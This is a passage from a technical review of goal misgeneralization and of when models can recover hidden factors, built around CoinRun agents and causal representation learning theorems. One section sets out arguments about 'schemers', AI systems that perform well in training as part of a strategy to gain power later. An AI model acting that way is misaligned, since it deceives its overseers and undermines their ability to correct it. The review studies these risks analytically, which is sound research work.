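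### Features that are easy to learn

Several features can also fit an image classifier's training labels, and researchers have studied image classifiers for longer. They often find simplicity bias, which means that networks tend to rely on features with a simple relationship to the label, sometimes even when a feature with a more complicated relationship predicts the label better.

In gradient starvation, features that are easy to learn suppress the learning of others. Once an easy feature gives the right answer for most training examples, little error remains to drive further learning. Brown and Young note that their agents' weak tendency to pursue crosses after training on a red diamond fits this pattern.

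*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Identifiability theorems concern what the data reveal about the label, so they account for predictivity but not availability.

In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, a core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and a spurious feature did so less often but reached the network at a greater strength. When the spurious feature was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. Adding layers increased this bias, while networks without nonlinear units showed little of it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that very wide two-layer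 networks have the bias with a standard nonlinear unit but not when they are linear.

The effect also appeared in images that contained a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the label. When the circle was much larger, a standard image classifier relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even though the square's colour predicted the label better.

Availability can explain why agents in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment were more likely to seek the dish when extra copies in the input made it more available.

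Forecasts that use availability have to measure it, and current measures are imperfect. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a spurious label rose with its correlation with the true label, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. In a dataset of bird photographs with several spurious features, the measure also failed to detect a spurious feature that the network learned later than another.

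### Does a large number of bad goals make one likely?

Researchers can't measure a saliency matrix for an AI system that nobody has built yet, or train hundreds of copies of it, so some arguments about such systems rely on how many bad goals would fit the training data. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines this reasoning for "schemers", systems that perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because many goals would give it a reason to score well in training. A system that scores well without scheming needs a more specific goal, such as the intended one or a close proxy. On this argument, more schemers than non-schemers fit the training data, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

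Carlsmith is cautious about this strict version because training might favour one class of systems over another. Suppose Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know which cuisine Bob prefers, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he ate. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious consideration unless there is some reason to think training avoids it.

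Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million such sums, and nearly all functions that fit the 992 examples get most of the others wrong. Yet trained networks do generalize to new sums.

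Networks can represent the bad solutions. Researchers have rewarded mistakes on additional data to produce classifiers that fit their training examples almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids these solutions even though there are many of them.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it assigns depend on how we describe the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole disc. Similarly,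 we can't infer the probability of a bad goal from the proportion of goals that are bad unless we know how training selects among them.

Some readers of Belrose and Pope's essay objected that it counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. A count of parameter settings could therefore correctly predict that networks generalize and still predict that they acquire bad goals.

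The addition example also has limited relevance to goal misgeneralization. A network that has only memorized its 992 sums fails on new sums of the same kind, but a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level succeeds on any number of new levels with the coin at the end. So although training favours solutions that generalize to new examples of the same kind, this gives no reason to expect an agent to seek the coin rather than run to the end.

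Belrose and Pope regard a goal as a summary of behaviour rather than a separate part of the system that training has to get right. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, which are usually flies in its normal surroundings. In their view, the frog has no precise inner goal, and evolution only had to make it behave well in the situations it was likely to encounter. But we can still ask about behaviour alone, such as whether the frog will snap at a black dot that isn't a fly. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is a major open question which learned patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

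A related argument is that training favours simple goals, and that schemers have a wider choice of simple goals than other systems. Carlsmith doubts that this matters much. By a rough calculation, a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. A capable model also needs such concepts to understand the world, so using one as a goal may add very little complexity.

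*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the intermediate position that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train AI systems.

### Measuring what training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define the probability that is missing from counting arguments. Let f be a function that makes no errors on the training set D. The probability that training finds f is

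P(f | D) = ∫ P(training from θ ends at f) p(θ) dθ

where θ is a setting of the initial weights and p(θ) is how likely the network is to start there. The integral averages over all starting points. A function can have a high probability even if it is one of very few that fit, as long as training leads to it from most starting points.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek in effect estimated such probabilities by training agents with many seeds and counting the results. This is practical when a run takes 40 minutes, as it did in their mazes, but not for the largest AI systems.

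Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, explore an approach that needs less computation. They estimate the chance that random initial weights would behave almost exactly like a given trained network. This chance matters under the volume hypothesis, which holds that training tends to find the low-error solutions that occupy the most volume in parameter space. For a language model with 31 million parameters, the chance is so small that its decimal form has about 360 million zeros after the decimal point, so the estimates are only informative when compared between networks.

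Scherlis and Belrose compared a normal image classifier with one deliberately trained to do badly on additional images. The second network ended training with the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts, although it had the larger one for much of training. The difference was measurable even on training images for which the two networks behaved alike. But it is unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes, and a network trained to make mistakes differs from one with the wrong goal. A closer test would compare a coin-seeker with an end-runner that plays the training levels equally well. The volume hypothesis would fit the results from CoinRun if the end-runner occupied the larger volume.

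## When can a model recover the hidden factors behind what it observes?

Brown and Young could forecast their agents' choices because they described every object by its colour and shape, but the agents received only pixels. A goal such as "reach the coin" also refers to a hidden factor, the coin's position, and the pixels depend on that position together with the light, the background and the rest of the level. Two related fields study when observations determine such hidden, or latent, factors. Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) assumes that the factors are statistically independent, while causal representation learning allows them to influence one another.

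Both fields model an observation as x = f(z), where z is the list of factors and f is an unknown mixing function. Different values of z always produce different observations, so x retains all the information in z. The learner is given many examples of x and has to find an encoder, a function that turns x back into z.

### Why independence is not enough

If f is linear, independence is often enough to recover the factors. Moran and Aragam explain that rotations are undetectable only when the factors are Gaussian. For example, two independent factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 fill a square. After a 45° rotation they fill a diamond, in which the value of one coordinate limits the range of the other. A learner can therefore reject the rotated version if the factors are known to be independent.

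This no longer works if f can be any smooth invertible function. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that infinitely many sets of independent factors then explain the same data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that in some of these sets, every factor depends on every true factor.

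We can build such a set from the two uniform factors, where the first is the coin's position and the second is the level's brightness.

1. Stretch each factor so that it follows a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Rotate the two Gaussians by 45°, which leaves them independent.
3. Squeeze each result back so that it is uniform between 0 and 1.

The new factors are again independent and uniform. A level with coin position 0.9 and brightness 0.5 now has the factors 0.82 and 0.18. Raising the brightness to 0.9 without moving the coin changes both new factors, to 0.97 and 0.50. A model that uses the new factors can reverse the three steps and then apply f, which gives exactly the same images, so no number of images is enough to tell which model is right.

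The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the true factors. To look for such structure, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels, they also couldn't tell which models had separated the factors well.

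### A second environment

Extra data of the right kind can remove the ambiguity. The simplest case has linear mixing and two independent standard Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂. Rotating them by an angle θ gives

w₁ = z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ

w₂ = z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

Each new factor has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is sin θ cos θ − sin θ cos θ = 0. So the rotated factors are also independent standard Gaussians, and the data have the same distribution for every θ.

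Now add a second environment with the same mixing, in which z₁ still has variance 1 but z₂ has variance 4. The covariance of the rotated factors becomes

(1 − 4) sin θ cos θ = −3 sin θ cos θ

At θ = 45°, the covariance is −1.5 and both rotated factors have variance 2.5, so their correlation is −0.6. A learner who knows that the factors are independent in both environments can reject this rotation. The covariance is zero only if θ is a multiple of 90°, which swaps the factors, changes their signs or does both. The learner doesn't need to know the variances in advance.

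A second environment does not always help. If both variances rise to 4, the covariance is (4 − 4) sin θ cos θ, which is zero for every angle. More generally, *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) requires that no two factors' noise variances change by the same ratio between two noise settings.

An environment can also meet the requirement and still be nearly useless. With variances of 1 and 1.1, the correlation at 45° is only about −0.05, and it takes about 1,800 observations to distinguish that from zero by two standard errors. A correlation of −0.6 takes about 11, even though the factors are equally identifiable in both cases.

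### Labels, interventions and paired views

Similar information also makes recovery possible when the mixing is nonlinear. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) describes results by Hyvärinen and colleagues (2019) and Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues (2020). In these results, the learner observes x together with an auxiliary variable, such as a class label, a time segment or an experimental condition. If the factors are independent at each value of this variable, and their distributions vary enough from one value to another, the learner can recover each factor separately. The factors' order remains unknown, and each recovered factor may be any invertible function of the true one, such as the cube of the coin's position.

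Factors that influence one another are harder to separate. An intervention changes how one or more factors are produced. A hard intervention cuts a factor off from its causes, while a soft one only changes how the factor responds to them. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements of the strongest theorems for general nonlinear mixing, which include two different hard interventions on every factor, each affecting that factor alone. When the requirements are met, the learner recovers every factor, though possibly in a different order and with each one changed by an invertible function.

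*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows soft interventions that affect several factors at once, without telling the learner which ones. It assumes that each factor is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The conclusion is weaker, because each recovered variable may still mix a factor with some of its direct causes, namely those that also directly cause everything the factor causes. For example, if a level's difficulty influences the coin's position, and the coin's position influences no other factor, the recovered "coin" variable may be a mixture of position and difficulty.

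Their theorem requires at least 2n + e + 1 environments for n factors, where e is the number of pairs of factors that remain dependent given all the other factors. For example, five factors with four such pairs require at least 15 environments.

Recovering the factors takes far fewer environments when the mixing is linear. In Lee and colleagues' method, each intervention holds a group of factors constant, so the observations vary only along the directions that belong to the remaining factors. The directions that several environments share narrow this down to a single factor. For a thousand factors, we could hold each one constant in a different set of six out of thirteen environments, since there are 1,716 such sets. For any two factors, some environment then holds the first constant but not the second, and another does the reverse. These thirteen environments and one without interventions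 are enough to find every factor's direction, even if the learner doesn't know which factors were held constant in which environments.

Acartürk and colleagues prove that a learner can recover a group of factors, called a block, from soft interventions that each affect several of them. The result requires that no factor in the block has a cause outside it, and that the interventions' effects together cover every direction within the block. The recovered variables contain all the information about the block and nothing else, but they may mix its factors in any invertible way, so the learner may not recover each factor separately.

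Paired views also identify blocks of factors. Two photographs of the same room under different lighting share the positions of the furniture but not the light. An encoder that gives the same output for both photographs, while preserving as much information as possible, recovers the shared factors as a block. SimCLR, a widely used method for training image networks without labels, creates such pairs by altering a single image in two ways. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that theorists later proved that an idealized SimCLR recovers the factors. The proof assumes that altering an image shifts its factors equally in all directions, which is unrealistic for the large crops that SimCLR relies on.

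A model can also recover the hidden factors by learning to predict class labels. Reizinger and colleagues cite a proof that, under a simple model of how classes generate images, an ordinary classifier recovers the factors up to a linear map. Related results apply to language models.

| Extra information | What the learner recovers | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable, with factors independent at each of its values | Each factor | Order and an invertible distortion of each factor |
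| Two hard interventions on each factor alone | Each factor | Order and an invertible distortion of each factor |
| Soft interventions in many environments | Each factor, mixed with some of its causes | Order and the form of the mixing |
| Linear mixing, with groups of factors held constant | Each factor | Order and scale |
| Soft interventions that together cover a block | The block as a whole | Any invertible mixing within the block |
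| Paired views | The shared factors as a whole | Any invertible mixing within the block |
| Class labels, under a simple generative model | All the factors together | A linear map |

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati et al., 2024) shows that 31 existing results follow from a single principle. In each case, the learner knows that certain observations have something in common, called an invariance. For paired views, the invariance is the exact values of the shared factors. When an intervention changes one factor, the invariance is the distribution of every other factor that the changed one doesn't influence.

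An encoder recovers the invariant block if its output preserves both the invariance and all the information about the block. The invariance must also be strict enough to fail if the output depends on any other factor. The principle applies even to invariances that have nothing to do with causes, but someone must still tell the learner which observations belong together. It doesn't directly cover the auxiliary-variable results.

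Yao and colleagues also prove that factors outside every invariant block generally can't be identified. An exception is possible if they are independent of the identified block and the encoder preserves all the information in the data. For example, suppose each pair of images shows the same level with the coin in two different places. The coin's position is the only factor the two images don't share, and these pairs don't guarantee its recovery if the designers tend to put coins in particular parts of a level.

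### Which ambiguities matter to a goal?

A goal might depend on one factor, the agent's closeness to the coin on a scale from 0 to 1. The ambiguities in the table needn't hinder the agent, just as the rotated variables needn't in the coin example. But they matter to a designer who wants to define the goal using the recovered variables, or to a forecaster who wants to infer the goal from those variables.

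An unknown order is easy to resolve because a few labelled examples show which variable measures closeness to the coin. A reversed sign is just as easy to correct, but overlooking it is more dangerous because an agent that maximizes the variable would then avoid the coin.

An invertible distortion that preserves order never changes which certain outcome is best, but it can change choices that involve gambles. Suppose an agent can have a closeness of 0.6 for certain or take an even chance of 0 or 1. The certain option has the higher average closeness, 0.6 against 0.5. If the recovered variable is the cube of closeness, the averages are 0.216 and 0.5, so an agent that maximizes the average of this variable takes the gamble.

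Under a linear map, the closeness is a weighted sum of all the recovered variables plus a constant. With n variables, n + 1 sufficiently varied and noise-free examples determine the weights and the constant. But changing a single variable alters several factors, so a designer can't treat that variable as the closeness.

Blocks are the hardest case. If one block contains both closeness to the coin and closeness to the end of the level, the theorem does not separate them. Someone still has to learn the right function of the block from labelled examples. If the coin is at the end of the level in all those examples, the labels fit either factor, so the goal is still ambiguous.

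Many theorems assume that every combination of factor values can occur. The original CoinRun levels violate this assumption because the coin is always at the end of the level, so the two positions that the designers treat as separate factors vary as one. Unrewarded footage with coins elsewhere could separate the factors if it also meets the other assumptions of one of the theorems.

### Natural latents

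The theorems above compare a learner's factors with the true ones. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) instead compares two learners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a photograph. Alice and Bob agree on how likely every combination of observations is, but they may explain the observations with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

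Two conditions matter:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so everything they have in common passes through it.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent is natural if it satisfies both conditions. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural. We can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the details of one portion doesn't help us predict those of a distant one.

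Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. If X₁ and X₂ each determine a latent, then both contain the information about it, and the mediator contains everything common to both. So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, Bob's latent determines hers.

The second theorem is that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

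The results also hold approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is unknown, and all biases are equally likely beforehand. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority result is almost redundant, because Carol can nearly always predict one batch's majority from the other batch unless the bias is close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair flip. By their theorem, the bias then determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

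Natural latents don't always exist. If X₁ and X₂ are single flips of Carol's coin, they are correlated, but neither flip determines anything about the other with certainty. The only redundant latent is a constant, which doesn't explain the correlation. If X₁ and X₂ are instead long batches of flips, the coin's bias is approximately a natural latent.

These theorems give some reason to expect that an AI system's concepts can be translated into human ones. Suppose a human concept is natural over two parts of the world. If an AI system predicts those parts the same way humans do and has a latent that explains their connection, then that latent determines the human concept, even if nobody trained the system on it. Wentworth and Lorell also expect many systems to converge on natural latents, because these are the most compact variables that carry all the shared information.

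But "determines" is a weak relation. Bob's latent in the second proof is just X₁, and a patch of raw pixels determines a bicycle's colour without representing it as a separate variable. The translation exists, but the theorem doesn't show how to find it or guarantee that it is simple.

A natural latent also has no preferred coordinates. Two frames from the same CoinRun level share the coin's position, the end's position and the layout of the walls. If those frames have a natural latent, it contains all three, and any invertible encoding of it is also a natural latent. A forecaster who wants to find the coin's position within it faces the same ambiguity as with a block.

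### When the concepts don't match

A model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Wentworth and Lorell trace the problem of mismatched ontologies to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularized the idea that theories with the same predictions can have radically different internal structures. Reizinger and colleagues give the example of colour, which we can describe by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and brightness. Both descriptions produce identical images, but a goal of increasing the amount of red involves one variable in the first and all three in the second.

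The conversion formula for colour is well known, but the problem is more serious if an AI system has an ontology that nobody knows how to translate. Most theorems about factors avoid this problem by assuming that there is one true set of factors and that the learner knows how many there are.

Wentworth and Lorell's results are useful here because they don't assume a shared ontology. Suppose people ask an AI system to keep a room at 21°C, and the system models individual molecules. While the air is close to equilibrium, temperature is approximately natural, so the system's model determines it. Then someone opens a window on a freezing day. Different parts of the room are now at different temperatures, so the redundancy condition fails. The system could regulate the average temperature, the temperature at the thermostat, or the temperature in the coldest corner. These were all the same in the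 earlier data, so that data can't determine which one people meant.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also demanding, because a system that predicts the world better than people do must disagree with them about some of it. The theorems require agreement only on the two chosen observations, but that agreement must be exact.

### From unlimited data to finite samples

Identifiability results usually assume unlimited data, but Lee and colleagues recently calculated how much data their method for linear mixing needs. The error in the estimated mixing matrix shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. In an earlier result for interventions on single factors, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it would take sixteen times as much. Lee and colleagues assume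 that the observations contain no measurement noise and that the factors' directions aren't too close to parallel.

For nonlinear mixing with an auxiliary variable, Jiang derives a required sample size proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)

Here d is the number of factors, ε is the acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and Δ measures how strongly the auxiliary variable changes the factors' distributions. Halving the error should again take four times as much data.

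The theory predicts that the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the amount of data, but in the best of Jiang's 15 simulated configurations it shrank in proportion to n^(−0.0014). At that rate, a hundred times more data reduces the error by 0.6% instead of 90%. Jiang attributes the discrepancy to training that stops before it reaches the best fit. If so, the formula describes how much information the data contain but not what a network learns from them.

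Reizinger and colleagues argue that this gap affects the whole theory of learning without labels. The theory usually ignores initial weights, batch size and the speed of learning, which can all affect what a network represents. Networks sometimes lose factors they should recover, a failure known as dimensional collapse. They can also learn factors that no theorem covers, if the representation is large enough and training lasts long enough. Reizinger and colleagues call for a broader theory that includes training dynamics, finite samples and inductive biases.

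They also caution against overestimating the benefits of large datasets. Networks trained on more data often seem to perform better under new conditions, but in the work they cite, this was because the larger datasets already included those conditions.

### Tests on a robot arm and a light tunnel

Researchers can test factor recovery only if they know the true factors, which is easy in simulations. For example, *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 simulated images and 3 million video frames with known causes.

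Acartürk and colleagues used a simulated robot arm whose hidden factors are the angles of its six joints. In the first test, they generated images that satisfied all the usual assumptions, including a pair of hard interventions on each joint. Their method recovered the angles with typical errors of 7 to 27 degrees, depending on the joint. They trained it without labels, but used 1,000 separate examples to convert the recovered variables into angles. A supervised method did about as well with labels for 5% of the data, and had errors of 2 to 6 degrees with labels for all of it.

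In the second test, the arm moved continuously, so successive images were similar and several joints moved at once. This violated the assumptions of the block theorem. The encoder produced 32 variables, and Acartürk and colleagues designated six to hold the information about the joints. These six explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles. Without the training penalty on leakage into the other variables, they explained only 23%.

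All 32 variables together explained 67% with the penalty and 77% without it. The unpenalized encoder therefore preserved more information about the joints, but spread it across variables that nobody would know to check. That encoder might be better for an agent but worse for a forecaster.

Tests on real equipment have gone worse. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a light tunnel from earlier work by Gamella and other colleagues. The tunnel is a long chamber with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarizers, a camera and several sensors. The five factors to recover were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarizers. The researchers set all five, so they knew the true values. They also ran each method on data from a noise-free simulation of the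 tunnel.

| Method | Extra information | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | An intervention on each factor | Failed, with a mean correlation of 0.285 with the true factors | Worked fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.891 |
| Multiview | Sensors that share some factors with the camera | Recovered the colours but not the angles | About the same |
| CITRIS | Sequences with known interventions | Failed, with matching variables explaining about 9% of the variation | Failed, at about 12% |

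The contrastive method's theory and implementation both assume that the same factors always produce the same image. Real lamps flicker and cameras add noise, which probably explains the failure. On the real data, the method also returned very different causal graphs from five random starting points. A forecaster could not have predicted this from an identifiability theorem without knowing how sensitive the method was to a small violation of this assumption.

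CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, and Gamella and colleagues couldn't establish why, even after reproducing experiments from the original papers and searching widely over training settings. They say a method can fail because the data violate the theorem's assumptions or because training doesn't find the solution that the theorem describes. They suspect both reasons apply to CITRIS and the multiview method.

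The multiview results are the hardest to reconcile with using the theorems as forecasts. The method compares the camera image with a second set of measurements and should recover the factors that the two share. It recovered the colours using light sensors, even though different colours can produce similar sensor readings, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. But the image encoder failed to recover the angle when the second measurement came from an angle sensor, which satisfies that assumption and measures the angle almost perfectly. The image did contain the angle, since a network with the same architecture learned to read it when given labels. Forecasts based only on this assumption would therefore have been wrong for both the colours and the angles.

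## What do sparse and modular mechanisms add?

The theorems on factor identifiability require data from suitably different environments, but they don't describe how environments usually differ. Many researchers assume that the world consists of separate mechanisms and that most of them stay the same when conditions change. If so, a learner can use the pattern of changes to separate hidden factors, and a forecaster has some basis for predicting what happens when familiar parts appear in new combinations.

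### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) states two such assumptions. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

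For example, weather stations at higher altitudes record lower temperatures. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. A model that predicts temperature from altitude should therefore work in both countries, but one that predicts altitude from temperature may not, because the best prediction depends on how common each altitude is.

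Suppose X causes Y, and each is either 0 or 1. Y equals 1 with probability 0.9 when X is 1, and with probability 0.2 when X is 0. Then something makes X = 1 more common without changing how Y responds to X.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(Y=1 given X=0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(Y=1) | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| P(X=1 given Y=1) | 0.82 | 0.95 |
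| P(X=1 given Y=0) | 0.11 | 0.33 |

We can describe the same data in the causal direction, as P(X) times P(Y given X), or in reverse, as P(Y) times P(X given Y). After the shift, the causal description needs one new number and the reverse needs three. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls this one of the main arguments for the efficiency of causal models.

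The same counting can show which variable is the cause. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) scores each candidate causal graph by how many of its conditional distributions change between environments. Here "X causes Y" scores 1 and "Y causes X" scores 2, so the first is the better explanation. If the shift had also changed how Y responds to X, both would have scored 2, and the scores could not have identified the cause.

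By this standard, the shift in CoinRun is sparse. One rule determines where the level ends, another puts the coin there, and a third gives 10 points for the coin. Moving the coin changes only the second rule. The agents still ran past the coin because they relied on the one relationship that changed. The hypothesis does not rule out this failure, because it limits how the world changes without limiting which relationships a network learns.

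### Separating factors by what affects them

Whether a change looks sparse depends on the variables used to describe it. When someone dims the light in a room, only one factor changes, but every pixel in a photograph of the room changes too. A learner that receives only pixels can therefore look for variables in which changes are sparse.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions. Their learner observes a series of images and the actions taken between them. In their example, the hidden factors are the positions of a tree, a robot and a ball. The actions steer the robot, the robot can push the ball, and nothing moves the tree. The learner must fit the data perfectly with a causal graph that has no more arrows than the true one.

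To see why counting arrows helps, suppose one action moves the coin and another moves the end of the level. The true graph has two arrows. A model that uses the sum and the difference of the two positions can fit the images equally well, but its graph has four arrows because each action changes both variables.

Under the theorem, the learned variable for factor i may contain some of factor j only if every action that affects i also affects j. In the robot example, the actions directly affect only the robot, so the learner recovers the robot's position separately. No action directly affects the tree or the ball, so their variables may contain any mixture of the three positions.

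Actions don't need to have a single target. Suppose one action affects the first and second factors, another affects the first and third, and another affects the second and third. The set of actions affecting one factor then never contains the set affecting another, so the learner recovers all three factors separately.

A similar rule for influences over time guarantees full separation if each factor influences its own future and no other factor's. The tree, robot and ball satisfy this condition even if the learner ignores the actions. But if the robot follows the ball, the two may remain mixed.

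Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with ten factors, ten actions and randomly drawn arrows from actions to factors. If each arrow exists with probability p, the rule allows a given variable to contain a given other factor with probability

(1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

The table compares this probability with the average correlation between the true factors and the matching learned variables.

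| Share of possible arrows present | Chance that the rule allows mixing | Correlation without a sparsity constraint | Correlation with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 6% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 6% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 39% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The method did best when about half of the arrows were present, so sparser is not always better. With 10% of the arrows, about a third of the factors aren't affected by any action, while with 90%, nearly every action affects nearly every factor. The rule separates factors that are affected by different sets of actions, and these sets differ most at intermediate percentages.

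The theorem also requires the effects of actions to vary enough. On action data that violated this requirement, the sparsity constraint still raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.86, but it made no difference on data with only influences over time.

Sparsity in how observations depend on factors can also help identify those factors. Moran and Aragam describe linear models in which each factor has at least two anchor features, observed variables that depend on that factor alone. This pattern rules out rotations, because a rotated factor would no longer have anchor features.

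### Many tasks that each need a few factors

Tasks can play the same role as actions. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that uses one encoder for many tasks. In each task, the correct answer is a weighted sum of a few factors, plus noise.

Without a preference for sparse predictors, the answers determine the factors only up to a linear map. For example, if the encoder outputs the sum u and the difference w of the coin's and the end's positions, a predictor can compute the coin's position as (u + w)/2. This predictor needs two variables, but it would need only one if the encoder had a separate variable for the coin. By the theorem, if every task's predictor is as sparse as the true one, the encoder recovers each factor, up to order and scale.

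The tasks must be diverse enough that, for every factor, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others. Suppose the factors are the positions of the coin, the end and a wall. Three types of task are enough: one that uses the coin and the end, one that uses the end and the wall, and one that uses the coin and the wall. If every task that uses the end also uses the coin, the condition fails, because the tasks without the coin never use the end. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that some groups of factors would then remain mixed. The theorem also assumes infinitely many tasks, with weights that vary continuously.

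Unlike many results in the field, this one allows the factors to be correlated. In tests on images of simple 3D scenes, the method separated strongly correlated factors, while an alternative that assumed independence did much worse. The theorem excludes perfect correlation, so it could apply if the coin were almost always at the end of the level, but not if it were always there.

The benefit for later learning is more limited. In a simulation where only 5% of the features mattered, separate factors and a sparse predictor improved predictions when there were very few examples, but the advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew. The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary CoinRun agent, because the agent has only one task.

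### New combinations of familiar parts

Other theorems use modular structure to predict what happens in combinations absent from training. In the simplest case, an image is the sum of one part for each object:

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

A learner that has seen the first object in position a and the second in position b, but never both at once, can work out the missing image:

f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀)

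where a₀ and b₀ are other positions that it has seen together. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, cite earlier work on such "additive decoders", which showed that this structure can support extrapolation to every combination of the observed factor values. The formula fails if one object hides another, because the image is then no longer a sum. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relax the assumption by letting objects interact, provided that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects.

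Yi and colleagues offer a more general account. In their models, an attribute such as an intervention or an environment label determines the distribution of hidden concepts, and the concepts produce the observations. For each attribute a, they compare the distribution of concepts c with the distribution under a reference attribute a₀:

Δ(c) = log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

Two models that agree on all the observed attributes also agree on a new one if and only if the correspondence between their concepts preserves Δ for that attribute too. If the new attribute could have any effect, the old data don't constrain that effect, so they don't guarantee agreement.

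The principle of independent mechanisms provides the missing constraint. If two interventions alter different mechanisms, the Δ for applying both is the sum of their separate Δs. Data on each intervention alone therefore determine what happens under both.

The interventions may also affect the same concept, if the model limits how they interact. For example, suppose a coin is normally equally likely to be high or low. Setting A makes the odds of "high" 3 to 1, and setting B makes them 2 to 1. If the settings don't interact, the odds with both are 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. If pairs of settings can interact, the learner has to see A and B together.

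Ten settings, each on or off, have 1,024 combinations. If the settings interact only in pairs, Yi and colleagues' result implies that the observations under the 56 combinations with at most two settings on determine the observations under all the others. These results let us predict observations, but to predict what an agent will do, we also need to know how it chooses.

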